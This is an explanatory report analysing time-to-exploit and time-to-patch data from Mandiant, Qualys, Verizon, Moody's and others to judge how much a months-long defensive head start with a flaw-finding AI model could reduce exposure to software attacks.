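# Time-to-exploit and time-to-patch data as a measure of what a defensive head start could achieve

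## The two intervals and what a head start would change

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a defect in software or hardware that lets an attacker do something the owner did not allow, such as read private files or run a program on the owner's machine. The vendor, the company or project that makes the software, releases a patch to repair the flaw. The patch protects a machine only after someone installs it.

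Security researchers measure two intervals in this process. Time-to-exploit is the number of days from the flaw's disclosure or the patch's release, depending on the source, to the first known attack. Time-to-patch is the number of days until the owner of an affected system has installed the fix. Time-to-exploit is now often a few days or less, and time-to-patch is often weeks or months.

The difference matters for a proposal about AI models that can find software flaws much faster than people do. This skill is as useful for breaking into software as for repairing it, so a developer would give such a model to chosen defenders some months before attackers can get anything comparable. The defenders would use that time to harden software, but it is unclear how much they could harden if patches take months to install and attacks take days.

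### One flaw from start to finish

*Windows of Vulnerability* (Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh, 2000) presented an early model of a flaw's life with six events: birth, discovery, disclosure, the release of a fix, publication, and automation, when attackers have a ready-made script. Later models mostly differ over which of these dates an outsider can observe. The table follows an invented example, a flaw in a file-transfer program that runs on 10,000 company machines.

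| Date | Step | Days from disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 14 May 2019 | Introduced: a programmer forgets to check the length of an incoming file name | −2,127 |
| 6 January 2025 | Found: an outside researcher notices the missing check | −63 |
| 9 January 2025 | Reported to the vendor | −60 |
| 3 March 2025 | Fixed: the vendor has a tested patch, still unreleased | −7 |
| 10 March 2025 | Disclosed: the vendor releases the patch with a public advisory | 0 |
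| 15 March 2025 | Attacked: first known attack | 5 |
| 9 April 2025 | Patch installed on half of the machines | 30 |
| 4 January 2026 | Patch installed on 95% of the machines | 300 |

Time-to-exploit in this case is 5 days. Time-to-patch is measured separately for each machine, so it is 30 days for the 5,000th machine patched and 300 days for the 9,500th. The patch gap is the time between the release of a fix and its installation on a given machine. Here it equals time-to-patch because the fix was released on the day of disclosure.

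The result depends on when the count starts. A company that installs the patch on 9 April may record 20 days instead of 30 if it counts from 20 March, when its scanner first reported the flaw. The meaning of "time to patch" also varies. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) builds on a 2015 framework in which the term covers the time from the report to the vendor's fix and excludes installation. By that definition, the invented flaw has a time to patch of 60 days, however long owners take to install the fix.

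The advisory of 10 March includes a CVE number, a public identifier that vendors, researchers and scanners all use for the same flaw. It consists of the letters CVE, a year and a serial number, so this one would begin with CVE-2025.

A zero-day is a flaw that attackers use before the vendor has released a fix. If the first attack had come on 1 March, the invented flaw would have been a zero-day, with a time-to-exploit of −9 days. An n-day is a public flaw that the vendor has fixed but that attackers can still use on machines without the fix. From 10 March onwards, the invented flaw is an n-day on every machine that still runs the old version.

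The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, a list of flaws with confirmed attacks. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets three conditions for a listing: the flaw has a CVE number, there is reliable evidence of attacks, and owners have a clear action to take, such as installing an update. An attempt on a honeypot, a decoy machine set up to attract attackers, counts as evidence of an attack. Scanning for vulnerable machines does not count, nor does a researcher's published demonstration of how an attack would work. The invented flaw could enter the catalogue once CISA had evidence of the 15 March attack.

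Owners who cannot install the patch at once can still use a mitigation, a measure that blocks or limits an attack without fixing the flaw. On 11 March, a company might cut the file-transfer program off from the internet and let staff reach it only from inside the building. The program still lacks the length check, but an outsider can no longer send it a file name. The machine may still be counted as open in patching statistics.

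Few real flaws follow the order in the table. In *The Flaw of Averages in Averaging Flaws*, Baker (2021) ordered six milestones by date for each of 473 flaws with known attacks. The most common sequence covered only 16% of the flaws, and there were more than a hundred others. For a quarter of the flaws, someone published exploit code (a working or demonstration attack) before the vendor released a patch.

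Who installs the patch also matters. *Events in a Vulnerability Lifecycle*, from CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, distinguishes software that customers run themselves from software that the vendor runs as an online service. Customers who run the software themselves normally have to hear about a fix before they can install it, while a vendor running an online service can install the fix unannounced. If the invented program were an online service, the vendor could have removed the flaw on 3 March, a week before anyone outside knew of it.

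### Median, mean and half-life

Patching times have a long tail, with many machines patched early and some left unpatched for years. A single average describes such data poorly, and different kinds of average can differ widely.

The research firm Cyentia worked through an example with 1,000 records drawn from 3.6 billion observations of flaws on company machines. In 750 records the owner had closed the flaw, and in the other 250 it was still open when observation ended. Among the closed records, the mean time to closure was about 70 days and the median was 20. The mean is higher because a few flaws took a year or more to close. Both figures leave out the open flaws, which tend to be the slow ones. Counting those as closed on the last day of observation raises the mean to 108 days and the median to 24, but they were still open then, and nobody knows how much longer they took to close.

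A survival curve deals with the open cases properly. It shows the share of affected systems still unpatched on each day after the count starts. The usual way to estimate it, the Kaplan–Meier method, multiplies together the daily chances of staying open:

S(t) = (1 − d₀/n₀) × (1 − d₁/n₁) × … × (1 − dₜ/nₜ)

Here d is the number of flaws closed on a given day and n is the number still open and under observation when that day begins. In Cyentia's sample, owners closed 10 of 1,000 flaws on day 0, which puts the curve at 0.99. On day 1 they closed 27 of the remaining 990, and the curve fell to 0.99 × (1 − 27/990) = 0.963. Another 23 flaws were still open when observation of them ended that day. They are excluded from the day 2 count, which starts at 940, but are not counted as repairs. After three months the curve stood at about 0.36.

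The half-life is the time owners take to patch half of the systems that are still unpatched. For the whole group, it is the day the curve crosses 50%, which is day 30 for the invented flaw. Unlike a true mean, the half-life can be calculated even when some machines never get the patch. Cyentia's curve stops short of zero, so the mean depends on how long the last systems will take to patch, which isn't known yet.

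The name "half-life" can mislead, though, because it comes from radioactive decay, where the rate is constant. At a constant rate, a half-life of 30 days would mean that 95% of machines had the patch for the invented flaw after about 130 days (30 × log₂ 20), but in the table this takes 300 days. The machines still unpatched after the first month are not a random half. They include forgotten servers and servers that people are afraid to restart, so a short half-life is little help in predicting how long the tail will take.

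The gap between the measures varies with the data. Empirical Security's *Remediation Half‑Life*, which covers some 3 billion findings from over 500 firms, gives a half-life of 159 days and a fairly close mean of 183. The measures differ much more in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026), which reports a median of 9 days from detection to closure for flaws in the KEV catalogue, but also that 35% of cases were still open 28 days after the listing. Both figures can be true because one counts from detection and the other from listing, and because cases that are still open have no detection-to-closure time to include in the median.

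Time-to-exploit has the same problem. *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2020) examined 3,164 flaws with published exploit code and found that the median time to publication of the code was 2 days, while the mean was 91. Attacks can also come before disclosure, which makes some values negative. If one flaw is attacked 60 days before disclosure and another 60 days after, their average time-to-exploit is zero, which describes neither. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy report positive and negative intervals separately, arguing that a joint mean mixes two populations.

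### The exclusive window

An exclusive window is a period in which chosen defenders have an AI capability that attackers do not yet have. In April 2026, for example, the AI developer Anthropic gave a group of mostly large US firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* calls this giving defenders "a head start".

The idea is slightly older than the programme. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner called the time between a dangerous capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". Toner argues that the cost of reproducing any fixed level of capability falls quickly, so restrictions can delay its spread but not prevent it, and the sensible course is to use the delay. Defenders can use an adaptation buffer without any AI, for example to train staff or plan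 for recovery. An exclusive window is a narrower idea, because it involves defenders using the new model itself.

Estimates suggest that a defensive head start would last several months. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) estimates that openly downloadable models usually trail the best ones by about eight months. According to Cyber Magazine (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects defenders to have six to twelve months.

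On the invented timeline, the model can act on everything up to 10 March. It could have found the missing length check on the first day of the window, or in 2019 had it existed then, and it can draft and test the fix. Chrome shows how short this stretch can get. In *Stronger with every update* (2026), Google's Chrome security team says that language models now write candidate fixes for most flaws, and that it takes one to two days in total to sort a report, fix the flaw, test the fix and release it. Users must then restart the browser, and the team names the wait for them to do so as a significant source of risk from n-day attacks. Chrome downloads its updates automatically, unlike much company software.

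Suppose the invented vendor became nearly as fast, cutting the time from discovery to release from 63 days to 3. Half of the machines would then be patched 33 days after discovery instead of 93. Reaching 95% would take 303 days instead of 363, a saving of about a sixth, because most of that time comes after release, when thousands of separate owners have to install the patch. A patch can break the system it protects, so administrators test it first and look for a time when the machine can be out of service. Ee and Kraprayoon give the example of a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike that disrupted airports in 2024.

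*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) makes the same division in a formal model that treats each flaw as a race. The defender has to detect the flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. The attacker has to detect the flaw, write an exploit and attack, or can take a shortcut by working backwards from the shipped patch. An AI model raises each side's chance of completing a step, but it does not change the rate at which users install patches, which is a separate parameter. In this game, the defender benefits from getting the AI model first, but not from both sides getting it at once, because the attacker's path is still shorter.

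That result supports the idea of a head start, but it is a weak measure of what one would achieve. The model's figures for what AI can do come from a panel of language models, and its installation curve rises in a straight line until every machine has the patch, whereas real curves flatten out long before that. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, studied the actual programme and found that firms with early access more than doubled their disclosures relative to Chinese and Russian firms without it, but could not observe whether or when users installed the fixes.

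Finding more flaws can also overload the people who have to deal with them. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models a company's repairs as a queue. In this model, once flaws arrive faster than staff can check, test and install the fixes, the backlog grows and sorting urgent flaws from trivial ones gets worse.

The harder problem is that a patch reveals the flaw it fixes. An attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program, see which lines changed and work out what was wrong with them. This used to take days or weeks, and people who found flaws relied on that delay. Under the convention Anthropic describes, they withhold the details for about 45 days after a patch so that users have time to update. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026), written for Google's flaw-hunting team Project Zero, now considers zero days between patch and attack a reasonable, though imperfect,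 assumption, because language models read patches so quickly. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) quotes a researcher whose team watched an attacker build a working exploit nine hours after disclosure.

Each flaw that defenders fix during the window starts a race between attackers and the owners of unpatched machines. Whether this helps depends on what attackers would have done otherwise. Suppose the window opens on 6 January 2025 and attackers get a comparable model six months later, on 6 July. If nobody has looked for the invented flaw by then, attackers may find it as a zero-day, when all 10,000 machines are vulnerable and the vendor has not started on a fix. If defenders found it in January, between 5% and 50% of the machines are still vulnerable in July. But unpatched machines have been under attack since 15 March, by people who might never have noticed the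 flaw without the patch.

If attackers would never have found the flaw, the release only does harm, but if they would have found it in the first week of July, every machine patched by then is a gain. Silvanovich reports that language models have raised the risk of several parties finding the same bug, which favours fixing early. The size of the gain still depends on how many owners install the patch before July.

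## Time from disclosure to attack

The value of a head start also depends on how quickly attackers exploit vulnerabilities. The most quoted measurements come from Mandiant, a Google-owned firm that investigates break-ins. The mean time-to-exploit it measured fell from about two months to below zero over seven years.

| Period | Mean time-to-exploit (days) |
|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | 63 |
| 2020 to early 2021 | 44 |
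| 2021–2022 | 32 |
| 2023 | 5 |
| 2024 | −1 |
| 2025 (estimate) | −7 |

Attackers now strike a week before the patch for some flaws, but the mean of −7 days in the last row does not show that this is typical. A few flaws exploited long before the patch can produce that mean even if attackers reached most of the flaws after it.

### How the mean fell below zero

Mandiant's series includes only flaws with a known attack. SoS-VO's *Time-To-Exploit* reports 246 of them for 2021–22, and Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* reports 138 for 2023. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), Mandiant's own summary of its annual report, gives the −7 figure without a sample size. For 2023, Mandiant measured the time to attack from the vendor's patch release. SoS-VO describes the 2021–22 time as measured from disclosure, which is often the same day.

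From 2021 onwards, the fall cannot be explained by Mandiant adding zero-days that it had left out of earlier means, since both counts are defined to cover attacks before the starting date as well as after it. None of these three accounts gives a rule for outliers, and leaving out a few extreme cases could change the result by weeks.

The mean time from patch to attack can fall even if attackers get no faster at exploiting either zero-days or n-days, because it also depends on the share of each. Zero-days made up 61% to 62% of exploited flaws in earlier years and 70% in 2023, according to CPO Magazine's *Mandiant: 70% of Exploited Vulnerabilities in 2023 Were Zero-Days*. Suppose that attackers exploit n-days 40 days after the patch on average, and zero-days 10 days before it. The overall mean is then 0.38 × 40 − 0.62 × 10 = 9 days with 62% zero-days, 5 days with 70%, and zero with 80%.

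With those invented numbers, the change in mix explains only 4 days of the drop from 32 days to 5. The decline in very late attacks probably explains more. CPO Magazine reports that in earlier years at least a quarter of the n-days went more than six months before anyone saw an attack, compared with only two of 41 in 2023. If n-days are 38% of the sample and a quarter of them take at least 180 days, those late cases add at least 17 days to a plain mean. The two late cases in 2023, among 138 flaws, add at least 2.6 days.

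Zero-days that stay hidden for a long time, by contrast, lower the mean. In an invented example of ten flaws, attackers exploit seven after the patch, on days 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 15 and 30, and the other three 2, 46 and 90 days before it. Counting days before the patch as negative, the mean is −7 days, the same as Mandiant's estimate for 2025. The median is 3 days, and owners had a patch before the first attack in seven of the ten cases. Without the two zero-days that stayed hidden longest, the mean is about 8 days.

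Real samples contain more zero-days than this one, so the real median may well be below zero. The mean alone cannot settle that.

The 41 n-days of 2023 better show how long defenders had to patch, because a fix was available to install. Attackers exploited 12% of them within a day of the patch, 29% within a week and 56% within a month. The median was therefore between a week and a month, although the overall mean that year was 5 days.

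How soon attackers used a flaw seemed to depend more on ease of attack than on publicity. Help Net Security describes a flaw in a WordPress payment plugin that was simple to exploit, and attackers used it soon after someone published exploit code. A flaw in Fortinet's remote-access software also had public exploit code and got immediate attention, but the attack required getting around several layers of memory protection, and attackers took much longer. Such difficulty has given owners extra time, and an AI model that is good at writing exploits could reduce that time.

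Patching can still prevent attacks when time-to-exploit is negative, because the figure records only the first known attack. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that the three flaws Mandiant's investigators met most often in 2025 were all zero-days. At least two groups attacked one of these flaws, in Microsoft's SharePoint Server, before the patch, and three more did so afterwards. Installing the patch quickly could still have protected a server from those three.

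Installing patches faster cannot prevent the first attack on a zero-day. That requires finding and fixing the flaw before attackers exploit it, which an exclusive window is meant to allow.

### Figures for 2026

Rapid7, a security firm, measures time to attack from public disclosure. In the third quarter of 2026, it tracked 43 newly attacked flaws of high or critical severity. Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, reports an average of three days from disclosure to attack. Attackers could exploit 34 of the 43 flaws without a login or any action by a user, which makes it easy to automate attacks on many machines.

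Rapid7's figure of three days is closer to Mandiant's figure for 2023 than to its −7 for 2025, but this does not show that attackers have slowed down, because the two companies use different methods. Rapid7 selects flaws by severity and starts its count at disclosure. Mandiant relies heavily on break-ins it has investigated, often at large organisations with valuable secrets, where zero-days are probably more common.

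Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published in September, gives a wider count covering January 2025 to August 2026. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) summarizes that count as 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August.

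The average number of exploited flaws per month rose about 70%, from 10.5 in 2025 to 18 in 2026. Zero-days rose from 8 a month to 11, and n-days from roughly 2.5 to 7. N-days account for more than half of the increase, although zero-days are still the larger group. Zero-days also jumped at the end of the period, which can't be seen in the averages. Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*, notes that Google counted 22 in August alone.

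If this shift raises the share of n-days among attacked flaws in 2026, the mean in Mandiant's series may rise even if attackers are exploiting n-days sooner than before. *The find-fix asymmetry* (xm4ch1ne, 2026) extends the existing trend to −10 days for 2026, but that trend is a poor guide if the mix of flaws is changing.

An AI research agent built by Hacktron AI found a flaw in BeyondTrust's software, which support staff use to control other people's computers remotely. The flaw let anyone run commands on the system without logging in. Google saw one group of attackers exploit it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups within seven days. They stole data, gained higher privileges and installed more malware, including programs that mine cryptocurrency.

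Nobody knows whether attackers would have found the BeyondTrust flaw on their own. Once it was public, owners had less than a week to install the fix before six groups were exploiting the flaw. According to Mascellino, Google treats such attacks on AI-found flaws as an early indicator, not yet an established trend.

Flaws found by AI may attract more attackers than the average flaw. Of the flaws that Google identified as probably AI-found, half allow remote code execution, compared with 26% of other flaws. Remote code execution lets an attacker run programs on the victim's machine over a network. Google thinks the difference is largely because researchers point their AI agents at infrastructure and at the boundaries that protect sensitive privileges. A programme that gives a strong model to chosen defenders would probably point it at similar targets, so the resulting patches would be worth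 an attacker's time to study.

### Why some series start at a year or more

Some published series fall far more steeply than Mandiant's. Ishii (2026), in the Japanese business magazine *Toyo Keizai*, reports that the average time to exploitation has fallen from 1.3 years to 1.6 days. These values resemble readings of the Zero Day Clock, a public website created by Sergej Epp, security chief at Sysdig. The clock shows 2.3 years for 2018.

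The way the clock dates an attack explains much of the difference. According to Zero Day Clock's *Methodology*, the count starts when a flaw appears in the US government's National Vulnerability Database. For flaws in CISA's KEV catalogue, the listing date serves as the attack date. CISA started the catalogue in November 2021, so a flaw published in June 2018 and attacked the next day would get a time-to-exploit of at least three years and five months if its attack date came from the catalogue. A flaw from July 2020 would get at least 1.3 years. CISA can list a flaw published in 2026 within days.

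The clock also draws on other records, which reduce the problem but don't remove it. jericho (2026), in *Zero Day Clock*, objects that almost nobody was tracking exploited flaws systematically in 2018. VulnCheck, a firm that keeps its own catalogue of attacked flaws, has existed only since 2021. People who reconstruct old attacks years later can often find a date by which an attack was known, but not the date it began. This makes the early intervals too long, so part of their apparent collapse reflects better record-keeping.

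The choice of average also affects the results. The newsletter Resilient Cyber gives the clock's median as 771 days for 2018, 84 days for 2021, 6 days for 2023 and 4 hours for 2024, but *Zero Day Clock*, a wiki page about the project, gives 56 days for 2024 and 23.2 days for 2025. An early description of the method on Zero Day Clock's own site replaces negative values with zero before taking the median, so that median could not fall below zero even if most attacks came before disclosure.

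Recent readings are also unstable. For 2026, the wiki page gives 9 hours, while Tom's Hardware's *AI shrinks zero-day exploit time from a year to a single day* gives a little over a day. By August the clock stood at −23 hours, according to the security company StackHawk (2026). All three figures show a fall, as Mandiant's do, but the size of the fall is weak evidence about attackers.

The security firm Flashpoint's series has a similar shape, falling from 745 days in 2020 to 44 in 2025, according to ThreatCluster's *Time to Exploit Vulnerabilities Drops 94% in Five Years*. Flashpoint's 2025 figure is about seven weeks higher than Mandiant's. Writers sometimes confuse the two series. For example, the news site Claw Times attributes Flashpoint's 44-day figure to Mandiant, whose own 44-day figure covers 2020 and early 2021.

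Articles also often credit Mandiant with the figure that attackers exploit 28% of flaws within 24 hours of disclosure. The figure matches VulnCheck's count for the first quarter of 2025, when 28.3% of 159 attacked flaws had evidence of an attack within a day of disclosure. Mandiant's nearest figures are 12% within a day and 29% within a week, for the n-days of 2023. VulnCheck's percentage covers only attacked flaws and would be far smaller as a share of all disclosed flaws.

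The mean time until CISA adds a severe flaw to its KEV catalogue also fell, from 61 days to 28.5, according to Rapid7 findings reported by xm4ch1ne. Earlier attacks may explain part of the drop. But CISA lists a flaw only after someone detects an attack, reports it and persuades CISA that the evidence is reliable, and any of those steps could also have become faster.

### Unseen attacks and late attacks

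Every series depends on someone noticing the attack. Mandiant considers its 2023 intervals conservative because many first attacks are never found or never precisely dated. If a victim reports only "mid-July" or "Q2 2023", Mandiant assumes the latest plausible date, so the attack may have happened weeks earlier.

Investigators can also discover that attacks began earlier than first thought. In September 2025 criminals sent extortion emails to companies that used Oracle's E-Business Suite, a set of business programs. Mandiant later found evidence that they had exploited a flaw in the software as early as August. Espionage can stay hidden much longer. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives an average of 393 days before victims discovered break-ins involving a backdoor called BRICKSTORM. Many companies keep their system logs for 90 days, so by then the record of how the attacker got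 in may be gone.

When early attacks go undetected, the measured time from disclosure to attack is too long, so attackers appear to speed up as detection improves. CPO Magazine suggests that part of the rise in zero-days in 2023 came from companies noticing attacks they would have missed a few years earlier. This effect is hard to separate from a real change in attackers' behaviour, though Mandiant says it has specific evidence of such a change.

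Recent flaws have the opposite problem, because late attacks on them may not have happened yet. Mandiant published its 2021–22 analysis in September 2023, when a flaw disclosed in January 2021 had been public for 32 months. It published its 2023 analysis in October 2024, when the oldest flaws covered had been public for about 21 months. A first attack two years after disclosure could therefore count in the earlier report but not in the later one. Attacks do occur that late. Onapsis' *More Aggressive Time-to-Exploit Vulnerability Trends Affect Oracle and SAP Security Too* describes continuing attacks on an SAP flaw 13 years after the vendor fixed it, although most are repeat attacks, which would not change the date of the first one.

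StackHawk acknowledges that late attacks are missing from the Zero Day Clock's recent years, but argues that this bias "can only pull a number toward zero". That is true when all the values are positive, but when a sample includes zero-days, leaving out late attacks can take the mean below zero. In the ten-flaw example, the mean was −7 days. If attackers first exploit an eleventh flaw from the same year after 400 days, the mean becomes (−70 + 400) / 11 = 30 days. The clock trims extreme values before averaging, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

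These statistics differ from an owner's actual risk mainly because they leave out most flaws. Google saw attacks on only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026. Media coverage and public exploit code give reason to expect an attack but do not guarantee one. Mandiant knew of no exploitation for 58% of the 2023 flaws that had media coverage and 72% of those that had public exploit code.

Other sources report higher shares. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) compares the number of newly attacked flaws with the number of new disclosures. The security vendor Penligent puts this ratio at about 1.4% for the first half of the year and cautions that it will grow as attackers exploit more of the recent flaws. KnowBe4's *Great Patching Lessons To Learn From The Zero Day Clock* cites an older CISA estimate of 4% and a Zero Day Clock figure below 1%.

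VulnCheck counted 495 exploited flaws in six months, more than three times as many as Google counted in eight, so the two evidently use different sources and standards of evidence. VulnCheck had evidence of an attack on or before the day of disclosure for 116 of its flaws (23%), whereas about 60% of the flaws in Google's 2026 data were zero-days. The security firm CrowdStrike found attacks before disclosure for 42% of exploited flaws, according to xm4ch1ne. A broad catalogue probably includes flaws in many minor products that attackers turn to only after an advisory appears, while investigators of serious break-ins see more zero-days.

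Because so few flaws are attacked, a count of patches greatly overstates the harm that a head start prevents. If defenders fix 431 flaws at random, perhaps only one of them would have been attacked, but nobody knows in advance which one. An attacker with a better model might also exploit flaws that are too much work today, and the share attacked in the past would then be a poor guide to the future.

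### More discovery or faster attacks

Security firms disagree about what changed in 2026. Christiaan Beek, who heads Rapid7's intelligence team, accepts that AI has led to the discovery of far more flaws but says that a matching rise in exploitation "hasn't materialized". Only 8% of the threat reports Rapid7 tracked in the third quarter described AI as a working part of an attack. In the documented cases, people still chose the targets, while AI helped with tactics and execution.

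Greig (2026) reports in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation* that Google's researchers attribute the rise in exploitation to attackers quickly weaponising high-risk flaws "rather than a flood of new zero-days". The researchers think attackers may now find it easier to have a language model compare versions of a program, read the patch and build an exploit than to look for a new flaw.

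Both views fit much of the same data. Disclosures doubled between January and August, while the monthly average of exploited flaws rose by about 70% from the previous year. By these figures, attackers have not kept up with discovery, which supports Beek's view. But exploitation rose most among flaws that Google rates as high-risk. The number of these exploited went from 28 in all of 2025 to 75 in eight months of 2026, and their share of all exploited flaws grew from about a fifth to more than half.

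Disclosures of high-risk flaws also increased, which may explain part of this. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw being discovered*, reports that they rose from 131 in January to 350 in August. Google attributes the increase to a wider range of affected vendors and to vendors releasing many advisories at once. If attackers exploit a steady share of serious flaws, more disclosures lead to more attacks even if attackers get no faster.

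The evidence that attacks are getting faster is therefore weaker than the evidence that they are becoming more common. Google's monthly totals count flaws, not the days from disclosure to attack. Its case for speed rests on examples such as BeyondTrust and a plausible account of how attackers use language models. Rapid7's 8% is not strong evidence against that account, because a model-written exploit can look the same to the victim as one written by a person.

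Newer observations favour Google's interpretation. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reported in November that state-backed groups and criminals were using systems of several AI agents to speed up break-ins. One such system turned flaws into working attacks by itself. This shows that real attackers have the capability, but not how often they use it.

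AI cannot explain most of the earlier fall, however, because Mandiant's mean time-to-exploit had already reached 5 days in 2023 and −1 in 2024, before AI agents were widely used. Even for 2025, Kutscher attributes the vast majority of successful break-ins to human and systemic failures, and does not regard it as a year in which AI directly caused breaches.

Rapid7's older data show the same pattern. Rapid7 (2023) studied 50 notable flaws from 2022 and found a median of one day from disclosure to attack. Attackers had exploited 56% of the flaws within a week. The increases Rapid7 gives imply that this share was about 50% in 2021 and 30% in 2020. The 71% for the third quarter of 2026 comes from a different selection of flaws, but taken at face value, the share rose less in the four years after 2022 than it did from 2020 to 2022. Individual attacks could already be just as fast in 2020, when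 Onapsis saw attackers exploit a serious SAP flaw 72 hours after its patch.

An exclusive window would keep one new tool from attackers for some months, but they would still have the methods they were already using to exploit many flaws within days. It would therefore not restore the 63 days between disclosure and attack seen in 2018.

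## Time to patch in companies

Companies are slow to install fixes even for flaws that criminals are already using. The most quoted measurement of the delay comes from Verizon, a US telecommunications company that gathers data on break-ins and patching from almost a hundred contributors each year. According to its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), organisations took a median of 43 days to completely fix a flaw from the KEV catalogue, up from 32 days a year earlier. They completely fixed only 26% of such flaws, down from 38%.

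Verizon's data for this edition cover November 2024 to October 2025. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point* reports that the sample covered more than 13,000 organisations and that the median organisation had 16 KEV flaws to patch, up from 11 the year before. The news site Blizine (2026) adds that organisations partly fixed another 58% of the flaws, presumably by patching some of the affected machines, and did nothing about the remaining 16%.

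In 31% of the breaches, up from 20%, attackers got in by exploiting a flaw. Exploitation was the most common way in for the first time in the report's 19 years. The security firm runZero (2026) points out that the other 69% began in other ways, such as with a stolen password or a deceptive email. Perfect patching would not have prevented most of those.

### The share still open over time

Some of Verizon's patching data come from Qualys, which sells software for scanning and patching company machines. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026) analyses about a billion records from more than 10,000 organisations, each covering one KEV flaw on one machine. The table shows the share of these cases still open at different times after CISA listed the flaw.

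| Days after listing | Nov 2022–Oct 2023 | Nov 2023–Oct 2024 | Nov 2024–Oct 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 70.7% | 60.0% | 68.1% |
| 28 | 34.8% | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| 91 | 19.4% | 14.6% | 20.6% |
| 182 | 11.7% | 9.2% | 13.4% |
| 364 | 7.3% | 5.1% | 9.0% |

In the latest year, about two-thirds of the cases were still open after a week, a third after four weeks and a fifth after three months. As in the invented example, the pace of closing cases slowed. If cases had kept closing at the same proportional rate as in the first four weeks, only about 3% would have been open after three months.

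The three-month figure of 20.6% is less certain than it looks. The main part of the same Qualys report, which uses calendar years, puts the share still open at 90 days in 2025 at 11.9%. The first figure is nearly twice the second, though Qualys calls the differences between the two parts slight.

The 9% in the last row is probably too high. Qualys published this analysis in May 2026, so it could not yet have followed any flaw listed after May 2025 for a full year. Yet it counts 47.3 million cases as open on day 364, almost the same as the 47.1 million open when observation ended. In each earlier year the two numbers differed by about four or five million, because owners closed some cases after the first year. The near match suggests that Qualys carried every open case forward to day 364, including cases it had followed for only a few months. Owners will have patched some of those cases before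 the year was up.

Qualys says that short observation makes the end of the curve look slightly better than it is, but carrying open cases forward would make it look worse than it is and flatten the curve. Qualys reads the small drop between day 280 and day 364 as a sign that companies will never fix these 47 million cases through their normal routines, but a shortage of long observations may partly explain why the drop is so small. This problem affects the figures for day 7 and day 28 much less, because most flaws had been listed for at least a month.

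Qualys also measures exposure in machine-days, the number of vulnerable machines multiplied by the days each one stays vulnerable. Follina, for example, was a flaw in a Microsoft support tool that attackers could trigger with a Word document. They were using it 30 days before disclosure. The average affected organisation had about 400 vulnerable machines and about 33,000 machine-days of exposure: 12,000 before disclosure, 6,200 in the next 23 days and 14,600 after that.

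Faster work in the first three weeks could therefore have removed less than a fifth of the exposure directly. Finding and fixing the flaw before attackers found it would have removed more than a third, which is the part an exclusive window is meant to address. But the machine-days are not equally dangerous, because only a few groups knew how to use Follina before disclosure, while ransomware gangs and other criminals were using it by the time the slowest owners were patching.

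### How 43 days and 87 days can both be right

The credit rating agency Moody's reports a median twice as long as Verizon's. *Risks posed by unpatched software flaws vary by industry and region* (Moody's, 2026) uses internet scans by Moody's affiliate Bitsight and covers about 9,500 companies and public bodies that Moody's rates. Half of the KEV flaws had disappeared from the scans after 87 days. The median was 59 days for KEV flaws used in ransomware attacks and 107 days for flaws outside the catalogue. Moody's repeated the 87-day and 107-day figures in a new report in October 2026, still using Bitsight data from February, according to *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026).

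The medians for exploited flaws now range from 9 days to 87.

| Source | One case is | Count starts when | Unfixed cases | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualys | a flaw on one machine | a company's own scanner reports it | left out | 9 days |
| Qualys | a flaw on one machine | CISA lists it | left out | 13 days |
| Verizon | a flaw across one organisation | someone detects it | probably left out | 43 days |
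| Moody's | a flaw on one internet-facing machine | an outside scan reports it | included | 87 days |

Bitsight can detect only machines that respond over the internet, and it tracked roughly 35% of the flaws in the KEV catalogue. It misses most staff laptops, which companies patch quickly, but detects firewalls, remote-access gateways and web servers, which tend to take longer to patch. A scanner inside the company detects both.

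An outside scan also cannot distinguish a patch from a mitigation. Moody's treats a flaw as closed once Bitsight has not detected it for 15 days, so an owner who moves a vulnerable server behind a firewall counts as having fixed it. The true time to install the patch may therefore be longer than 87 days.

Poireault describes the 87 days as time since disclosure, but under the method Moody's published in April, the count starts at first detection. Bitsight often needs days or weeks after disclosure to detect a new flaw, which is another reason to think 87 days understates the whole delay.

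Verizon's figures look worse than Qualys' partly because an organisation has to patch every affected machine before a flaw counts as fully fixed. Owners closed 91% of the cases in Qualys' latest year. If each machine had a 91% chance of being patched, independently of the others, a company with 14 affected machines would patch them all only 27% of the time (0.91¹⁴ ≈ 0.27), close to Verizon's 26%. Patching is not independent in practice, since one administrator often patches many machines at once, but the calculation shows how most machines can be patched while most companies still have at least one that is not.

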